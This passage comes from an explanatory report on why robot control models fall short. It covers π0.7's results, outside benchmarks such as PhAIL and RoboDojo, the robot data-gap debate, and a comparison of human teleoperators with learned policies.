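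Physical Intelligence's strongest published results are for π0.7, a general model it released in April 2026. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model matches the specialist models the company had trained with RECAP to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes, and sometimes works faster. Its training data includes recordings of those specialists practising, along with data from other robots and from people. Each recording has notes on how fast and how well the robot did the task, so the model can learn from poor attempts and a user can still ask it for a fast, good one.

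π0.7 also did things that nobody had demonstrated to it. It folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. When the researchers asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers found only two of their own recordings that involved an air fryer, and both showed a robot closing one.

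Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October an online service that lets businesses adapt the company's models. They upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model and usually run it on the company's servers. One customer's wheel loader, with nobody in the cab, scoops up material and tips it into a dump truck in Utah. Another's two-armed robot smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly. Some customers had trouble with their network connections. The service suits work that can tolerate the extra 100 or 200 milliseconds a distant server can add, such as scooping gravel from a pile that stays still.

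The wheel loader clip plays at twice normal speed and the parts robot clip at normal speed. At the fastest speed Dream Labs used, eight times normal, a minute of work takes 7.5 seconds to watch. Viewers can't judge from sped-up footage how well a robot reacts, because moving slowly is one of the easiest ways to cope with outdated images.

### What 96% is worth

If a robot succeeds at each step 96% of the time, and failures at different steps are independent, it completes ten steps in a row with probability

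0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

So it fails at about a third of ten-step jobs.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 96% | 66% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Real failures often cluster in difficult scenes, so whole jobs succeed somewhat more often than the table implies. It also matters what is treated as a step. If the 96% at Mercedes-Benz is the success rate for complete kits of ten parts, the robot handled each part correctly about 99.6% of the time. If it is the rate for single parts and the robot picks one every ten seconds, it makes about 14 mistakes an hour. 智东西 quotes a reader who said the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

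*GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the logistics company GXO could put up to 1,000 Apollo robots into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed.

Low reliability describes the failures without explaining them, so it doesn't compete with the other explanations. A robot may be unreliable because it has seen too few examples, can't feel its grip or reacts late. But feedback has a special role, because a robot that notices a failure can try again. If a robot with a 96% chance of success at each step notices every failure and can retry once at the same odds, its success rate rises to 99.84% per step, and from 66% to 98% over ten steps. If it notices only half of its failures, its success rate over ten steps is 81%. This feedback can be slow. A check one second after each grasp would be enough if the failure hasn't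 broken anything. The gripper monitor FAR, described in the section on faster reactions, works this way.

### Tests by outsiders

Companies choose their own test tasks and usually compare their models with older ones, so tests by others are useful. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four openly available policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another using a Franka arm with an ordinary two-fingered gripper. In 396 of the roughly 990 recorded runs, people did the same task by controlling the arm remotely. The best policy took about seven times as long per item as the people did.

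That ratio combines slowness with failure. An item that the robot loses for good counts as taking 240 seconds. Suppose a person takes 10 seconds per item and never fails, while a robot takes 30 seconds for 80% of the items and loses the rest. The robot's average is then 72 seconds, about seven times the person's, although its successful moves take only three times as long.

The results also show a trade-off between speed and reliability. ACT, a much smaller policy than the other leaders, came third on average time but was the most likely to beat a human's time on a given item, so it must also have had more very slow or failed attempts. The top two policies, π0.5 and GR00T, were too close to rank. Arkhangelskiy's survey of 13 papers found that most ran only 10 to 20 trials per condition and none gave a margin of error. Detecting a difference of five percentage points by counting successes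 would take 600 or more trials.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports a smaller test, with 20 trials per task on a low-cost arm. Every policy moved a pen successfully in 70% to 95% of trials, but none succeeded in more than 10% when sorting objects by colour. Both tasks used the same arm, gripper and cameras, and each policy is about equally slow on both. Sorting mainly adds the need to choose the right object, so the failures suggest a gap in what the policies had learned.

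*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger effort, with 42 simulated tasks, 18 real ones and 30 policies. A non-profit foundation runs its ranking. The simulated tasks test generalisation, memory, precision, long jobs and open-ended instructions, but reaction speed isn't a category. Scenes include up to 25 stray objects. In one memory task, the robot sees an object disappear on a conveyor and must later pick out a matching one. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures of existing policies to weak reasoning about time, poor precision, limited generalisation and sensitivity to physical conditions, all of which can cause failure even when nothing in the task moves by itself.

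### Is it the data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap", roughly the time a person would need to read the text that trained a large language model. At 240 words a minute, day and night, 100,000 years of reading comes to about 12.6 trillion words. The 10,000 hours of robot recordings used to train π0 amount to just over a year. Goldberg doubts that video, simulation or teleoperation can close the gap soon. He recommends that engineers first use conventional methods to build robots useful enough to sell, then collect data from them as they work. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company he co-founded.

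Words and hours can only be compared loosely. A second of video contains far more raw information than the three or four words a person reads in that time, but most of it repeats the previous second. Nobody knows how many hours of robot experience are equivalent to a trillion words, so the gap could be much smaller or larger than the slogan suggests.

Companies that bet on scale reply that the data is coming, and from more sources than teleoperation. On Physical Intelligence's website, a partner that packs online orders praises VLAs as a recipe that "improves in performance with data scale rather than engineering hours" and says its robots have improved considerably with each generation from π0 to π0.6. Physical Intelligence also reports that skills begin to transfer from human video to robots as the models grow. Apptronik has opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin to collect robot data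 with DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). DeepMind also used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of practice variations.

Working robots could add a lot of data. If GXO's 1,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would record about 830 years of experience a year. They would need 120 years to reach Goldberg's figure, while 100,000 robots would need just over a year. However, most of those hours would show similar boxes in similar aisles, and π0.7's gains came from the variety of its data as well as the amount. Goldberg and his opponents agree that robots need more data, and disagree mostly about whether engineers must first make the robots useful by other means.

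The data explanation has good support for tasks in which nothing moves by itself. It accounts for π0.7's trouble with the air fryer and for T-Rex's gains from video and touch recordings. It explains results with moving objects less well. π0.5 still did badly in the DynamicVLA team's tests after fine-tuning on their recordings, and DynamicVLA got much worse when the researchers changed only the timing of its commands.

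### Hands and generalisation

Brooks is the best-known advocate of the view that robots lack adequate hands and, above all, a sense of touch. Touch is a form of feedback, so evidence that touch helps supports the broader claim about feedback, even when that evidence doesn't bear on speed. The mechanical quality of the hand is a separate issue from feedback.

One way to test whether the hand limits performance is to keep it fixed and change the model. *LM-X* (2026) did this with seven tasks on four real robots, with 20 trials per task. All the models had the same demonstrations, camera views and robots. LM-X, which also learns to predict its own progress and uncertainty, succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 50.7% for GR00T N1.7 and 36.4% for π0.5. Its developers ran the comparison, so it may favour LM-X, but a difference this large shows that the hardware didn't limit the weaker models.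 In one task, LM-X inserted a part and then aligned two small screw tips to within millimetres in 80% of trials.

Sometimes the hardware seems to be the limit. π0.7 folded shirts with heavy industrial arms that have imprecise grippers. It succeeded as often as expert operators who had spent an average of 375 hours steering other robots but were using these arms for the first time. The operators would presumably improve with practice, so a better model might also do better on the same arms.

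Weak generalisation is harder to distinguish from a shortage of data than from delay, because the usual way to improve generalisation is to train on more varied data. Delay alone does not explain GR00T N1.7's failures in VLALagBench, since it often failed even with no delay and an almost stationary target.

### The person at the controls

The performance of human operators is the strongest evidence against the claim that slow feedback is the main limit. On the clothes-folding robot, an operator's reaction time plus the delays of the camera and arm comes to around 300 milliseconds, compared with a delay of about 127 milliseconds when π0.5 controls it. The operator also feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Yet in Arkhangelskiy's test, operators using the same arm and gripper as the policies were about seven times as fast as the best policy.

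Pauses for computing can't explain a gap of that size. A robot that moves for half a second and then stops for 0.1 seconds takes 1.2 times as long as one that never stops. To take seven times as long, it would have to stop for three seconds after each half-second of movement, and π0.5 needs far less computing time than that on a desktop graphics card.

T-Rex's demonstrations support the same conclusion, since people steered its hands through every test task. Developers normally keep only the successes, so the recordings don't show how often the operators failed. But the recordings do show that the hands could do the tasks when controlled by people who reacted slowly and got almost no touch feedback.

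The first of three replies is that an operator's delay is longer than a model's, but the operator may be acting on fresher information. A person watches continuously and can change a movement at any moment. A model that carries out half a second of movement from each picture acts on information about 370 milliseconds old on average, including camera and arm delays. With the 2.5-second bursts standard on LIBERO, the average is about 1.35 seconds. A person also usually sees at once when the gripper has closed on nothing. Differences in feedback could therefore explain some of the gap in Arkhangelskiy's test, although he didn't vary how often the policies received a new picture.

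Second, people are good at prediction. They have handled objects all their lives and know roughly how a spoon will tip or a towel will fold, so they need fewer corrections. Table tennis professionals beat the much quicker Ace partly by predicting well. But this considerably weakens the case that feedback is the main limit, because a model with equally good predictions could also manage with slow feedback, at least until something unexpected happened.

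The third reply is that operators avoid needing fast feedback by slowing down. In the 1960s, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell found that people steering a remote arm with a delayed view moved a little, stopped to see the result, and moved again. If a job takes ten such moves, a delay of half a second adds about five seconds and does no other harm. This works as long as objects stay still while the operator waits. Operators do so badly with fast-moving objects that the DynamicVLA team had a program make its recordings instead. Delay may not be the only cause, since a remote operator may also have a poor view of depth, but the result is what the theory of delay predicts.

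The objection therefore defeats the claim for tasks in which objects stay still until the robot moves them. A person can do most of these tasks despite slow feedback and missing touch, so something else must be holding the models back, most likely what they have learned. The objection doesn't work for fast tasks, because the operators fail at those too. Tasks with hidden contact fall in between. People can do them without touch, but slowly and with many failed attempts, like the woman who lit a match with anaesthetised fingertips.

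### Which limit comes first

Each of the rival explanations can be right for some tasks. For each kind of task, it helps to ask which limit a developer would have to remove first to see a large improvement. The ordering below is a judgement based on the experiments in this and earlier sections, and individual tasks will depart from it.

| Kind of task | First limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving familiar objects that stay still | Reliability and working pace | 96% success in the Mercedes-Benz trial; people about seven times as fast in PhAIL |
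| New tasks, objects or instructions | Generalisation, and the variety of data behind it | π0.7 left the air fryer task unfinished without coaching; no policy got above 10% at sorting by colour |
| Long jobs with many steps | Reliability per step, and noticing failures | 96% per step gives 66% over ten steps |
| Contact that cameras can't see | Touch, in a form the model can use | LingBot-Touch features raised success with a zipper from 11% to 55% |
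| Objects that move steadily | Knowing the object's speed, then delay | Correcting for true velocity raised π0.5 from 54% to 73%; a 100-millisecond delay cut its success at setting down a bowl from 71.5% to 40.5% |
| Pushes, slips and bounces | Delay | DynamicVLA succeeded in 47% of all trials but 26.5% of those with pushes |

Most of what companies now sell or test falls in the first three rows, where faster feedback would help least. The last three rows include much skilled handwork, most sports, and any work alongside people who move unpredictably. DeepMind has already added some quick correction for work near people in Gemini Robotics 2.5, which can adjust its movements during a task to avoid hazards. This raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people.

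A task can also move down the table when a company speeds the robot up. A gripper that approaches a bin at 5 centimetres a second travels 1.7 centimetres in 340 milliseconds, the average age of the images in the first section's example. At seven times that speed, which would match a human operator, it would travel 12 centimetres, more than the width of most things it has to pick up. The robot can close some of the gap in pace by hesitating less and failing less often, which is largely how practice made Physical Intelligence's robots more productive. Closing the rest requires faster movement, and then the age of the images matters even if the spoons and batteries stay still.
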